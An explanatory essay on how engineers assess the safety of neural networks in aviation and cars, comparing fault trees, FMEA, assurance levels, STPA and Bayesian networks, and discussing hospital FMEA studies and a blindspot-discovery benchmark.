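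Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues against using FMEA and fault trees for AI. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, a software failure in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. The failure recurs whenever the same timing does, though it can look random, and only a change to the design removes it. Khlaaf concludes that measuring software's safety through random failures is technically infeasible and would not help engineers find the design flaws.

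"Infeasible" is too strong, since Pai could calculate how many images a test of the sign detector needs. A better objection is that nobody can tell from a miss rate of 0.001 which signs the network misreads or why.

Khlaaf also calls the behaviour of learned models non-deterministic, which weakens the argument. If a network gave different outputs for the same input, some of its failures would be random in the ordinary sense, and engineers could measure their rate. Some language models behave this way because they sample their words partly at random, but Pai's sign detector does not.

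Khlaaf does not give up probabilities altogether. In one example, a language model produces text biased against some groups, and Khlaaf rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as "occasional", between 0.001 and 0.1. The likelihood belongs to a hazard of the system in use, not to a component, so the example is consistent with the view that rates describe surroundings. But this hazard is almost the same as a wrong output. An analyst would have to estimate its likelihood by counting biased answers to a realistic sample of requests, which is also how one would estimate the model's failure rate.

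### What the draft standard says

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) presents the committee's seventh draft in slides for a meeting with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The committee considers a deployed model to be software, which is either correct and qualified for use, possibly with a list of known problems, or incorrect and not qualified. It treats only the hardware, such as sensors, graphics processors and memory, as failing at random.

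The same slide describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This fits the first statement only if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements, and the requirements allow some errors. For example, if the requirements allow a sign detector to miss the sign in up to 10% of images, a detector that misses it in 9% is correct. The committee therefore still needs an error rate, but uses it as a pass mark for the network instead of entering it in a fault tree.

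The first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It also excludes components that need either of the two highest levels of development rigour. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for those levels.

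The standard is behind schedule. A first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a target of the third quarter of 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. It also lists a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. EASA's rulemaking proposal of November 2025 already refers to the draft standard.

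### Levels of rigour instead of probabilities

Aviation engineers assess the safety of aircraft and their systems under the guide ARP4761A, using methods that include fault trees. They develop software under a separate guide, DO-178C. Pai explains that the software guidance deliberately avoids failure probabilities.

Engineers begin with the worst credible effect of a failure. The severity of that effect determines a numerical safety target and a development assurance level, which sets how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test their work. Level A is the most demanding. The team has to show that hardware met the numerical target, but for software it only has to show that it did the work the level requires.

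Suppose a warning light can fail because of its wiring or because of a programming error. Analysts include the wiring's failure probability in the fault tree but leave out the programming error's, which has the same effect as setting it to zero. They rely on the development process to have made dangerous errors rare enough to omit, though they don't believe the program is perfect.

An assurance level can't be converted back into a probability. EUROCAE notes that a failure with catastrophic effects requires level A on a large passenger aircraft, while the same failure may require only level C on many small aircraft. The difference reflects how much society demands of each kind of aircraft, not how often a particular program fails.

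Carmakers use a similar scheme. The industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, has four levels, from A to D, with D the strictest (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). At level C, the standard highly recommends that software degrade gracefully when it detects an error. At level D, it also highly recommends an independent parallel channel.

Khlaaf recommends basing risk assessments for AI on MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. Under this standard, analysts combine the severity of the possible accident with the software's degree of control over the hazard. They don't rate software by severity and probability alone, because the probability that a software function fails is hard to determine and can't be based on historical data. The combined rating sets how much analysis and testing the software needs, so a network that can apply a vehicle's brakes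 by itself gets more scrutiny than one that only advises the driver, even if the worst accident is the same. The standard also requires an assessment of hazards from AI and autonomy, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to defence procurement.

The standard's current version is revision E, which the U.S. Department of Defense confirmed as valid in *MIL-STD-882 Revision E Notice 1* (2022). A military working group has been reviewing it, and NDIA conference slides from 2023 set out the steps towards a first draft of revision F. In May 2026 the Air Force was still using revision E. The local rules at one of its test centres, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), keep the standard's five categories of software control but relabel them A to E. For software in category E, engineers need only state that it has no effect on safety.

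### A fault tree without numbers

An engineer can leave a network out of the probability calculation but still include it in the fault tree, as Zeller did with the rover's deficiencies, to see whether the network alone can cause an accident.

Consider the taxiing aircraft with the sign detector, and let the top event be "aircraft passes a No Entry sign". The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so this takes at least two failures. With D for a distracted crew, M for a sign that the network misses, C for a camera failure and W for a failure of the warning system:

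top event = D · (M + C + W)

The minimal cut sets are {D, M}, {D, C} and {D, W}. The network appears in only one of them, alongside the distracted crew, so its errors can't cause this accident unless the crew is also distracted.

The controller can also apply the brakes, a function that Pai left out of the calculation. For this function, let the top event be "aircraft brakes hard for no reason", with F for a sign that the network reports where there is none, and B for a fault in the brake controller:

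top event = F + B

Now {F} is a minimal cut set with one member, so the network alone can cause the unwanted braking. The designers could have the brakes come on only if the aircraft's airport map also shows a sign at that position. If K stands for an error in the map, the cut sets become {F, K} and {B}. The engineer has found a weak point and a remedy without knowing how often the network reports false signs.

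The tree can't show whether the remedy is good enough, because the set {D, M} is the same whether the network misses one sign in ten or one in ten million. The engineer also has to notice anything that causes both failures. If low sun can both dazzle the crew and hide the sign from the camera, low sun is a cut set with one member.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a network's assurance level to be lowered merely because the network is part of a larger system.

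### Ladkin's oracles

Another way to avoid a failure rate is to ask which of the network's answers the system will ever use. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) develops this idea in a critique of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety-related systems. The report dates from January 2024 and contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin warns that the difference between guidance and requirements may matter little outside the standards world, because courts use such documents as evidence of accepted practice. The report's successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

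TR 5469 describes an AI system as a model, which represents knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that answers queries. For example, a hospital's software might query a model for the areas of a scan that look abnormal. The model may be "vague", meaning that the questions put to it have no exact answers, and still be accurate when judged against experts and what later happens to patients. It may also be traceable, if it can give a chain of reasoning that a doctor can check.

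In Ladkin's account, engineers can assess safety without a failure rate. They need to know which queries the system raises and whether they can argue that the model is accurate on them. For example, if a car will only ever be driven in one country, it doesn't matter that its network misreads foreign signs.

This works well if the model is accurate on every query the system raises. If it is wrong on some of them, the engineer has to ask how often those queries arise, which leads back to Pai's sum. Standards define functional safety in terms of risk, and Ladkin calls relating accuracy to risk "the big question" and leaves it open. Ladkin also notes that statistical methods could in theory evaluate safety-related software but remain controversial.

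Ladkin's main criticism of TR 5469 is that its description, in which an algorithm queries a model for a prediction, does not fit networks that control things. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls, and its crew had to steer with engine thrust alone. NASA later flew an MD-11, a similar aircraft, in which the pilots moved the controls as usual and a neural network translated the movements into thrust commands. The network's output went to the engines, so a wrong output could cause harm directly. Ladkin says that safeguards must therefore go between the controller and whatever carries out its commands.

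Ladkin thinks such a controller must be accurate on every input within the operating conditions. Nobody can test every input, though. According to a NASA account that Ladkin quotes, the approach for later research aircraft with adaptive controllers was to simulate a very large number of randomly chosen cases. If some of those cases fail, the fraction that fail is an estimate of a failure rate.

### Random faults in the chip

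Engineers who deny that a network has a failure rate still accept that the chip running it has one. Radiation can flip bits in memory at unpredictable times, but the rate of these flips can be measured.

The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit flips. Computers often store a network's parameters as 32-bit numbers, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent, which sets the number's size. For a parameter of 0.5, flipping the least significant bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which will almost never affect the answer. Flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38, which could ruin every answer that depends on it.

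Salay and colleagues describe a random change to a network's connections as a conventional fault in the platform that runs the network. Engineers can imitate such faults by breaking connections or changing parameters at random and counting how often the output changes. Suppose a chip suffers one bit flip in 100,000 hours and 2% of flips change an answer (both figures are invented). Flips that change an answer then occur at a rate of 0.00001 × 0.02 = 0.0000002 per hour. Engineers can include these flips in a fault tree as a basic event with that rate, separate from the network's own errors.

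A bit flip in a stored parameter also has a lasting effect. Until the computer reloads its memory, it runs a slightly different network that gives wrong answers on its own fixed set of inputs. These errors are systematic even though a random flip caused them. Reloading the original parameters removes them, but would not remove errors learned in training.

The 2% depends on the network and the images it receives, as well as on the chip. A flipped parameter that matters only for pedestrians at night has no effect on a daytime drive. Since even this accepted hardware rate depends partly on the surroundings, the same dependence is a weak reason to deny that a network has a failure rate.

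### Whether rigour makes a network correct

Assurance levels are useful only if more rigorous development leads to fewer dangerous errors. For an ordinary program, the connection is easy to follow. Developers write requirements, trace the code back to them, and measure how much of the code their tests run. Code that no test has run may contain an error that nobody has had a chance to see.

Developers learn almost nothing about a network from that last check. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

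Salay and colleagues examined the 75 software development techniques in the car industry's standard, 34 of which apply to individual components. Some apply to networks unchanged, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers read a program step by step. Some have no equivalent, including the rule against using one variable name for several things.

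Retraining can change a network's weaknesses, so a team also can't assume that a review of one version applies to the next. Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone could make the error rate low enough for the strictest levels. They recommend adding protection around the network, such as a second pedestrian detector trained on different data. A disagreement between the two detectors would then reveal a possible error.

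According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a related concern that the ARP6983 draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished network. The agency expects companies to set requirements for several measurable characteristics, including expected error, statistical confidence in the results, and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. For a classifier, expected error is what Pai calls a failure probability.

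Defenders of assurance levels can reply that nobody proved the link between process and correctness for ordinary software either. Regulators came to trust that link through long experience, and they could gain similar experience with networks by starting where errors do little harm. The FAA has begun to do this with a small network that Collins Aerospace developed to suggest efficient cruising altitudes to pilots, who decide whether to follow them. The FAA and the company agreed on what evidence would be enough to approve the network at level D, a low level of rigour.

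This is a sensible start, but it will provide little evidence about levels A and B. When a pilot ignores a poor altitude suggestion, there is no accident to investigate and perhaps no record that the network was wrong. To learn from such cases, airlines would have to record every suggestion and check it afterwards, which would also give them an error rate.

Another reply is to stop relying on a prescribed process. In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues study a learned system that aligns an aircraft with a runway. They base their safety argument on "overarching properties", general properties that any acceptable system should have, and support them with explicit premises that a reviewer can challenge. This avoids assuming that a careful process produces a correct network. But if one premise is that the network rarely misjudges the runway's position, someone still has to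 state how often it does and under what conditions.

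## The view that tables and trees should give way to other models

Engineers disagree about whether to give a neural network a failure probability, but both sides worry about its wrong answers. Others think this leaves out a large class of accidents, in which every part does what its designers asked and the harm comes from how the parts interact.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several examples of accidents in which no component failed, including the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut off the engines. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 m above the surface. Since the sensors behaved as expected and the software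 met its requirements, an FMEA of either part might have found nothing wrong.

The same can happen to a car with a neural network. Suppose engineers specify a detector that finds vehicles 80 m ahead for a car that drives at up to 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s². From its top speed, the car needs 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 m, to stop. A later update raises the top speed to 40 m/s and so the stopping distance to 100 m. Braking from the new top speed, the car hits a stopped truck at about 18 m/s, although the detector, the brakes and the update all work as specified. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives a detection range that doesn't suit the operating conditions as an example of a flawed specification.

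Leveson and Thomas criticize an assumption behind both FMEA and fault trees, that analysts can study each part of a system alone and then combine the results. This works only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the system and there are no feedback loops. A driving network is in a feedback loop, because each braking or steering command changes the next camera image. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI in general, that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

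The criticism is a little too strong. An FMEA of the whole car would have a row for "brakes too late", and a good analyst might trace that failure to the detection range. But nothing in the detector's own worksheet would lead anyone to check the range.

### The four steps of STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask which commands would be dangerous and what could lead to them. One example system is a "highway pilot", which drives a car on motorways. A neural network finds vehicles ahead in camera images, and a controller decides when to brake.

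Analysts first state the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. One hazard for the highway pilot is that the gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter than the car's stopping distance.

They then draw the control structure, which shows each controller, its commands, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. The highway pilot sends braking commands to the car, and the network's list of vehicles is part of the feedback. The software uses this feedback to build a process model, an estimate of where the other vehicles are. The driver is also a controller and can take over.

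In the third step, analysts check four ways in which each command could be unsafe.

| Kind | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | Highway pilot does not brake when a collision is imminent |
| Provided | Highway pilot brakes hard on a clear road with another car close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Highway pilot starts to brake when the car can no longer stop in time |
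| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Highway pilot releases the brakes while the car is still closing on a truck |

The first entry is an example from ISO 21448, a car industry standard, as reported in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023). The others are invented. Every entry includes the circumstances, because a braking command is dangerous only in some circumstances. Analysts assume the worst case, so they list an unsafe command even if a safeguard should catch it.

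The four kinds look a lot like Molloy and McDermid's guidewords, but analysts apply them to the commands that move the car. They don't consider the network missing a vehicle until the fourth step, where it is one possible reason for an unsafe command.

That step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could happen. In the standard's scenario for the first entry, the process model shows no imminent collision because the feedback is inadequate. A sensor may be blocked or badly mounted, or a message may arrive late because the car's data network is busy. For a learned detector, analysts would add the case where it misses a vehicle. For the third entry, they could write a scenario in which nothing is broken but the detector reports the truck at 80 m, which is too late at 40 m/s. The remedy is to limit the whole car's speed to √(2 × 8 × 80), or about 36 m/s, and to less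 than that once any delay is included.

### A drone that learned to fly through a forest

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to a network they had trained by reinforcement learning to fly a simulated delivery drone. The drone must cross a forest, stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and deliver its package within 0.5 m of the target.

A single network turns the drone's sensor readings into actions, so the control structure has no separate part for avoiding obstacles. Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission into phases and treated "obstacle avoidance" as a single command. They listed four ways it could be unsafe: the drone takes no evasive action near an obstacle, takes evasive action when there is no obstacle, acts too late, or acts too weakly.

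In ordinary STPA, analysts work out the loss scenarios from the control structure. Here they couldn't read the network's logic, so they flew the drone in simulation and looked at what went wrong. These are the results for avoiding a tree.

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone broke the 0.25 m limit even in still air, where every flight past a single tree succeeded. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have missed this. With a cluster of three trees, also in still air, the success rate fell to 90%.

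The paper's conclusions are weaker than its method. Senczyszyn and colleagues judge the drone safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, where 5% of flights failed. They describe sets of 20 flights, but even 20 successes in 20 flights would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. They attribute most failures to avoiding action that was too weak, but include action that was too strong under the same entry. They planned further training in wind but did not report its results.

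They also say that RL-STPA isn't guaranteed to find every loss scenario, because tests may miss rare cases. With a learned controller, the fourth step became a count of failures under chosen conditions, much like O'Brien and colleagues' test of the robot.

### Glare as a basic event

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can cause harm without a malfunction. They arise from what the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) calls functional insufficiencies, which means a specification with gaps or a component that doesn't perform well enough. The 2022 edition is still current, though ISO began a study for a revised draft in July 2026.

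Under the standard, an insufficiency leads to harm only when a triggering condition activates it. For example, glare from a low sun is a triggering condition for a detector that works badly when facing the light.

According to *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025), the standard says analysts may work from causes to effects or from effects to causes, with or without numbers. The standard recommends STPA and cause tree analysis, a version of the fault tree in which triggering conditions can be basic events, as in Zeller's tree for the rover.

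As with the rover's weakness at dusk, the analyst multiplies how often glare occurs by the share of vehicles that the detector then misses. An ordinary AND gate leaves out that share, because under its logic glare and the weakness together always cause a miss. An "inhibit gate" can include the share as a conditional probability, but Adee finds few examples of its use.

Adee argues that cause trees inherit three assumptions from fault trees that are not justified in the standard: causes produce their effects with certainty, every event either happens or doesn't, and the basic events are independent. Light doesn't fit well as a yes-or-no event because its strength varies continuously. Weather and road conditions are hard to treat as independent because rain makes roads wet.

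Czarnecki and Kuwajima show that a tree can be more flexible than this. They define its events as patterns of errors over time, such as the total time a detector misses an obstacle during an approach, and set limits on how often these patterns may occur. This handles errors that matter only when they persist, but not conditions that influence one another.

### Traffic density and hidden objects

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different diagram for such conditions, the causal Bayesian network. This kind of network, which is not a neural network, has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. A table for each effect gives its probability under every combination of its causes.

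Gansch and colleagues use the example of a car with two sensors, each with its own recognition software, and a program that combines the results. The car rarely misses an object unless both sensors miss it. Sensor 1 has trouble with small or partly hidden (occluded) objects. Sensor 2 has trouble with dense traffic and distant objects. They chose the probabilities for illustration and did not measure them on a real system.

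Dense traffic also causes occlusion because vehicles hide one another. In the example, 40% of traffic is dense. An object is largely hidden 15.4% of the time in dense traffic, 5.4% of the time in light traffic and 10% of the time overall. A tree of independent yes-or-no events uses the overall 10% for all traffic. It therefore puts the probability of dense traffic and a largely hidden object occurring together at 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, but the correct figure is 0.4 × 0.154 ≈ 0.062. This combination is especially dangerous because it impairs both sensors.

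Gansch and colleagues calculated each condition's importance in both models, meaning how fast the probability of missing an object rises as the condition becomes more likely. The figures are in units of 0.0001.

| Condition | Tree | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Object distance | 3.92 | 3.52 |
| Object size | 3.78 | 3.12 |
| Occlusion | 3.36 | 4.39 |
| Traffic density | 2.94 | 3.35 |

Occlusion moves from third place to first, so a team with the budget to address only one condition might choose differently depending on the model. The comparison is slightly confounded because the Bayesian network also replaces the tree's exact gates with slightly imperfect ones.

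The figure of 4.39 also overstates the effect of occlusion itself, because hidden objects are more common in dense traffic, where Sensor 2 performs badly anyway. The car's overall miss rate is 2.49 times its miss rate for objects in full view, but putting every object in full view without changing the traffic would reduce misses only by a factor of 1.97.

The Bayesian network can also separate the two ways traffic causes misses. Compared with light traffic, dense traffic multiplies misses by 8.13 through its effect on Sensor 2, but only by 1.19 through occlusion. The team should therefore work on Sensor 2 to make the car safer in dense traffic.

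### Bright images and sunny days

Another of Gansch and colleagues' examples shows how a correlation can lead engineers to make a detector worse. A camera-based detector misses 5.5% of objects. The weather is sunny 60% of the time, rainy 30% and snowy 10%. Weather affects both how bright objects are and how well the detector works. The percentages below follow from the paper's probabilities.

| Brightness of object | Missed among objects this bright | Missed if all objects were this bright |
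|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

When the mix of weather is held fixed, as in the last column, high brightness is the worst of the three levels. Brighter looks better in the middle column because most bright objects appear on sunny days, when the detector does well for other reasons.

If an engineer acted on the correlation and used software to brighten the images, the share of missed objects would rise from 5.5% to 5.66%, whereas acting on the causal effect and shifting the images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. These probabilities are constructed too. The example also assumes that an image brightened by software is as good as one taken in brighter light, although software can't restore detail that the camera didn't record.

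The changes are small, but a fault tree can't reveal this kind of mistake. Its basic events are independent, so correlation and causal effect are always equal in it.

### Missing numbers, missing data and missing conditions

STPA does not produce probabilities, so it can't show that a system meets a safety target. The German car industry association VDA (2025) says that teams also need an FMEA if they want to quantify the risk. Supporters of STPA might reply that a worst-case analysis is meant to find behaviour to prevent, however rare it is. That reasoning works for the limit on the car's speed but is less helpful for a network's misses, which engineers can reduce but not eliminate.

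Sources also disagree about how much effort STPA requires. Leveson and Thomas say it costs much less than the older methods. VDA rates the effort as medium to high and says the documentation takes much longer, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls the process labour-intensive.

Bayesian networks need more data than fault trees. In Gansch and colleagues' tree, the probability of occlusion does not depend on anything else, while the Bayesian network needs separate probabilities for each of the nine combinations of three object sizes and three levels of traffic. Five causes at three levels each would give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, many of them rare. *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) argues that Bayesian networks, like fault trees, handle complex, interrelated conditions poorly, and proposes a tree based on fuzzy logic, which allows a condition to be partly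 true.

A more basic problem is that someone still has to name the conditions. If nobody thinks of glare, it will be missing from the loss scenarios and the Bayesian network, just as it would be from a fault tree. Adee gives the example of Volvo's self-driving cars, which could not detect kangaroos in Australia because of the way the animals move. The National Academies expect systems on open roads to meet new kinds of objects even within their specified operating conditions. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, says no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

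Defenders have partial answers. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, use data to find conditions that experts had overlooked. They select scenes by running statistical tests against a Bayesian network. Experts then suggest what might be causing trouble in those scenes, and the team adds these factors to the network and tests again. In Adee's case study of a laser-based vehicle detector, this process added traffic density to the model.

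This is probably the best reply, because it doesn't depend on the experts anticipating everything. But people can only discover conditions that appear in the data, and kangaroos, for example, won't appear in data from a test drive in Sweden.

### Feeding the fault tree

Many defenders of this view don't want to abolish tables and trees. VDA says STPA results can supplement an FMEA. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) used STPA to look for triggering conditions and produced 103 scenarios, 55 of which were relevant to ISO 21448. The rest mainly involved faults in control units or communication networks, which a conventional fault tree could include as basic events.

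Dai goes in the other direction, converting a fault tree for failed object detection into a Bayesian network. When detection fails, the network gives a 58.72% probability that occlusion is present and a 45.76% probability of bad weather. Dai treats these as the leading contributors, but the percentages alone don't establish that, because occlusion could be almost as common among the objects the car detects.

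A Bayesian network can also supply better numbers for a tree. In Gansch and colleagues' example, the sensors' misses are related only because both depend on traffic density. An analyst can therefore draw a separate tree for each level of traffic, multiply the sensors' miss rates within it, and weight the result by how common that traffic is. The paper's probabilities give:

| Traffic | Share | Sensor 1 misses | Sensor 2 misses | Weighted probability that both miss |
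|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.4 | 0.01627 | 0.02480 | 0.000161 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.01469 | 0.00448 | 0.000020 |
| Light | 0.3 | 0.01370 | 0.00296 | 0.000012 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.01502 | 0.01215 | 0.000193 |

Multiplying the two overall miss rates, as a single tree would, gives 0.000183, which is only about 5% too low. A defender of fault trees could fairly say the dependence hardly matters here. It would matter much more if Sensor 1 also performed badly in dense traffic for a separate reason.

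Three trees are easy to manage. If the sensors shared five conditions with three levels each, the analyst would need 243 trees, and a Bayesian network would be a much simpler way to keep track of them.

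## Whether a list of failure modes can be shown to be complete

Analysts can include only the conditions that somebody has named, however many fault trees they draw and even if they use a Bayesian network instead. A list of wrong outputs is complete by logic, but an entry such as "pedestrian missed" doesn't identify when misses will happen or what would prevent them. A list of causes is more useful for that, but it has no natural end. Engineers who have listed fog, low sun and careless labels could still add umbrellas, mirrored shopfronts and people in carnival costume.

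Logic can't prove that a list of causes is complete, so it matters how much careful analysts leave out and whether they can measure what they omit. Some of the clearest evidence on what FMEA users miss comes from hospitals, which began using the method in the 1990s.

### Two teams, one process

FMEA does not reliably produce complete lists, since two competent teams analysing the same process can list mostly different failure modes. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises the results of FMEAs that two teams at English teaching hospitals carried out in 2009 on how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Each team found about 50 failure modes, but only 17 were on both lists, so each team missed about 33 that the other found. They agreed no better on causes. One team listed 21 and the other 32, with 10 in common. The risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 for one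 team and 4,518 for the other.

Some of the disagreement could come from wording. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, allowed for this by counting partial matches. They studied a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups of five, matched by profession, worked on the same day with the same facilitators and diagram of the clinic's tasks. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on a structured "what if" discussion and listed 61.

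Of the 72 risks from the FMEA, 16 had a full match on the other list, 14 had a partial match and 42 had none. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA group gave the highest rating and marked for further analysis, none had a full match and seven had no match. The other list came from a shorter session, which may explain some of the gaps, but it also included 33 risks that had no match in the FMEA.

Agreement seems to have been higher in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021), in which two teams analysed how pharmacists dispense medicines at a hospital pharmacy in Sri Lanka. The teams listed 48 and 42 failure modes. The paper's table lists 24 shared modes, roughly half of each team's total. The paper also gives 69 of the combined 90 as common to both teams, but this can't be a count of shared modes because one team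 listed only 42. Some of the agreement may come from everyone working in the same pharmacy and the same researcher leading every meeting.

These participants were health workers, and those at the warfarin clinic had never used such a method. Experienced engineers analysing a familiar pump would probably agree more. But much of that agreement would come from decades of records on how pumps fail, and a team analysing a new network doesn't have such records.

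### What both teams missed

Comparing two lists shows only what one team missed and the other found. To look for failures that both teams had missed, Shebl, Franklin and Barber checked the antibiotic lists against three years of the hospitals' incident reports (*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 2012). Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, and in two the prescriber had written the wrong route for giving the drug.

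The teams had named about 83 modes between them, but two missing types accounted for 41% of the reported incidents. The number of modes missing from a list does not reliably indicate what share of failures the list misses.

The omitted doses are good evidence for the short, logical list. An analyst who applied the guideword "omitted" to the step "give the dose" would have listed this failure without needing any imagination. The teams could also have found it in the hospitals' database, which already contained the incidents. The sample is small, though, and covers only incidents that staff noticed and reported.

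Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 health professionals who had not taken part to review the lists. Only three replied, and one pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

Both groups at the warfarin clinic missed problems that earlier investigations had found, including problems with communication with family doctors and the safe handling of needles. Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to the scope of the task diagram, which covered only work under the clinic's direct control. The most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. The FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. An FMEA that starts from a block diagram of a car's software has the same weakness, because the diagram leaves out road workers and cyclists.

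Potts and colleagues then estimated the total number of risks with a method that biologists use to count fish. A biologist tags some fish, releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch has tags. The FMEA group had found about 37% of the other group's risks, counting a partial match as half. If its 72 risks were also 37% of all risks, the total would be 72/0.37, or about 195. A refined version of the formula gives 190. The two groups had found about 110 between them, which leaves about 80 on neither list.

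The same arithmetic for the antibiotic teams gives 50 × 50/17, or about 147 failure modes, of which 64 were on neither list. Both totals are probably too low, because the method assumes that every failure mode is equally easy to think of. In practice some are obvious to everybody, which inflates the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are.

### FMEA against STPA

A different method might leave less out, but comparisons of FMEA with STPA, which looks for unsafe commands instead of failed parts, have had mixed results. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) compared STPA, extended to cover security, with a variant of FMEA that includes security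 vulnerabilities. STPA could take longer but helped the analysts identify more hazards. In a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari reports that in some systems STPA has found faults that the traditional methods had missed.

These comparisons can't show that either method is complete, because nobody had a complete list of hazards to check against. If one method finds 60 hazards and another finds 40, an engineer still doesn't know whether there are 65 hazards or 600. The results also depend on who does the analysis. Two teams that both used FMEA agreed on only 17 of 83 failure modes, so a difference of that size between an FMEA and an STPA could come entirely from differences between the teams.

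### Weaknesses planted on purpose

Researchers can get around the lack of a true list of a neural network's weaknesses by building the weaknesses in themselves. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) does this with a test called SpotCheck. The researchers generated images of simple shapes and trained networks to tell whether an image contained a square. For certain kinds of image, which they call blindspots, they deliberately gave the wrong answer in training. In a simple case, the network might learn to be wrong about every image with both a square and a circle.

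They made 100 set-ups this way, each with one to three blindspots. The blindspots were quite specific, each defined by five to seven features such as an object's colour, size or texture. The networks were almost never right on images inside a blindspot and were right on about 99% of the others, so the researchers could be confident that their list of blindspots was complete.

They then ran four programs that search for blindspots automatically. Each program received a trained network and a set of correctly labelled images, and returned up to ten groups of images, each a possible blindspot. PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues designed, compresses the network's internal description of each image to two numbers, so that each image becomes a point on a plane. It then finds clusters of points with similar confidence scores, and ranks those with many errors and a high error rate first.

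A group of images matched a blindspot if at least 80% of the images belonged to that blindspot. A blindspot counted as found if the matching groups together covered at least 80% of it. Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment with real photographs and lowered both thresholds to 50%. They planted blindspots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in networks that had to tell whether a picture contained an animal.

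| Program | Blindspots found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The table doesn't give the number of false groups for the photographs because nobody could count those groups. A network trained on real photographs may have blindspots that nobody planted, so a group that matches no planted blindspot could still be a real blindspot.

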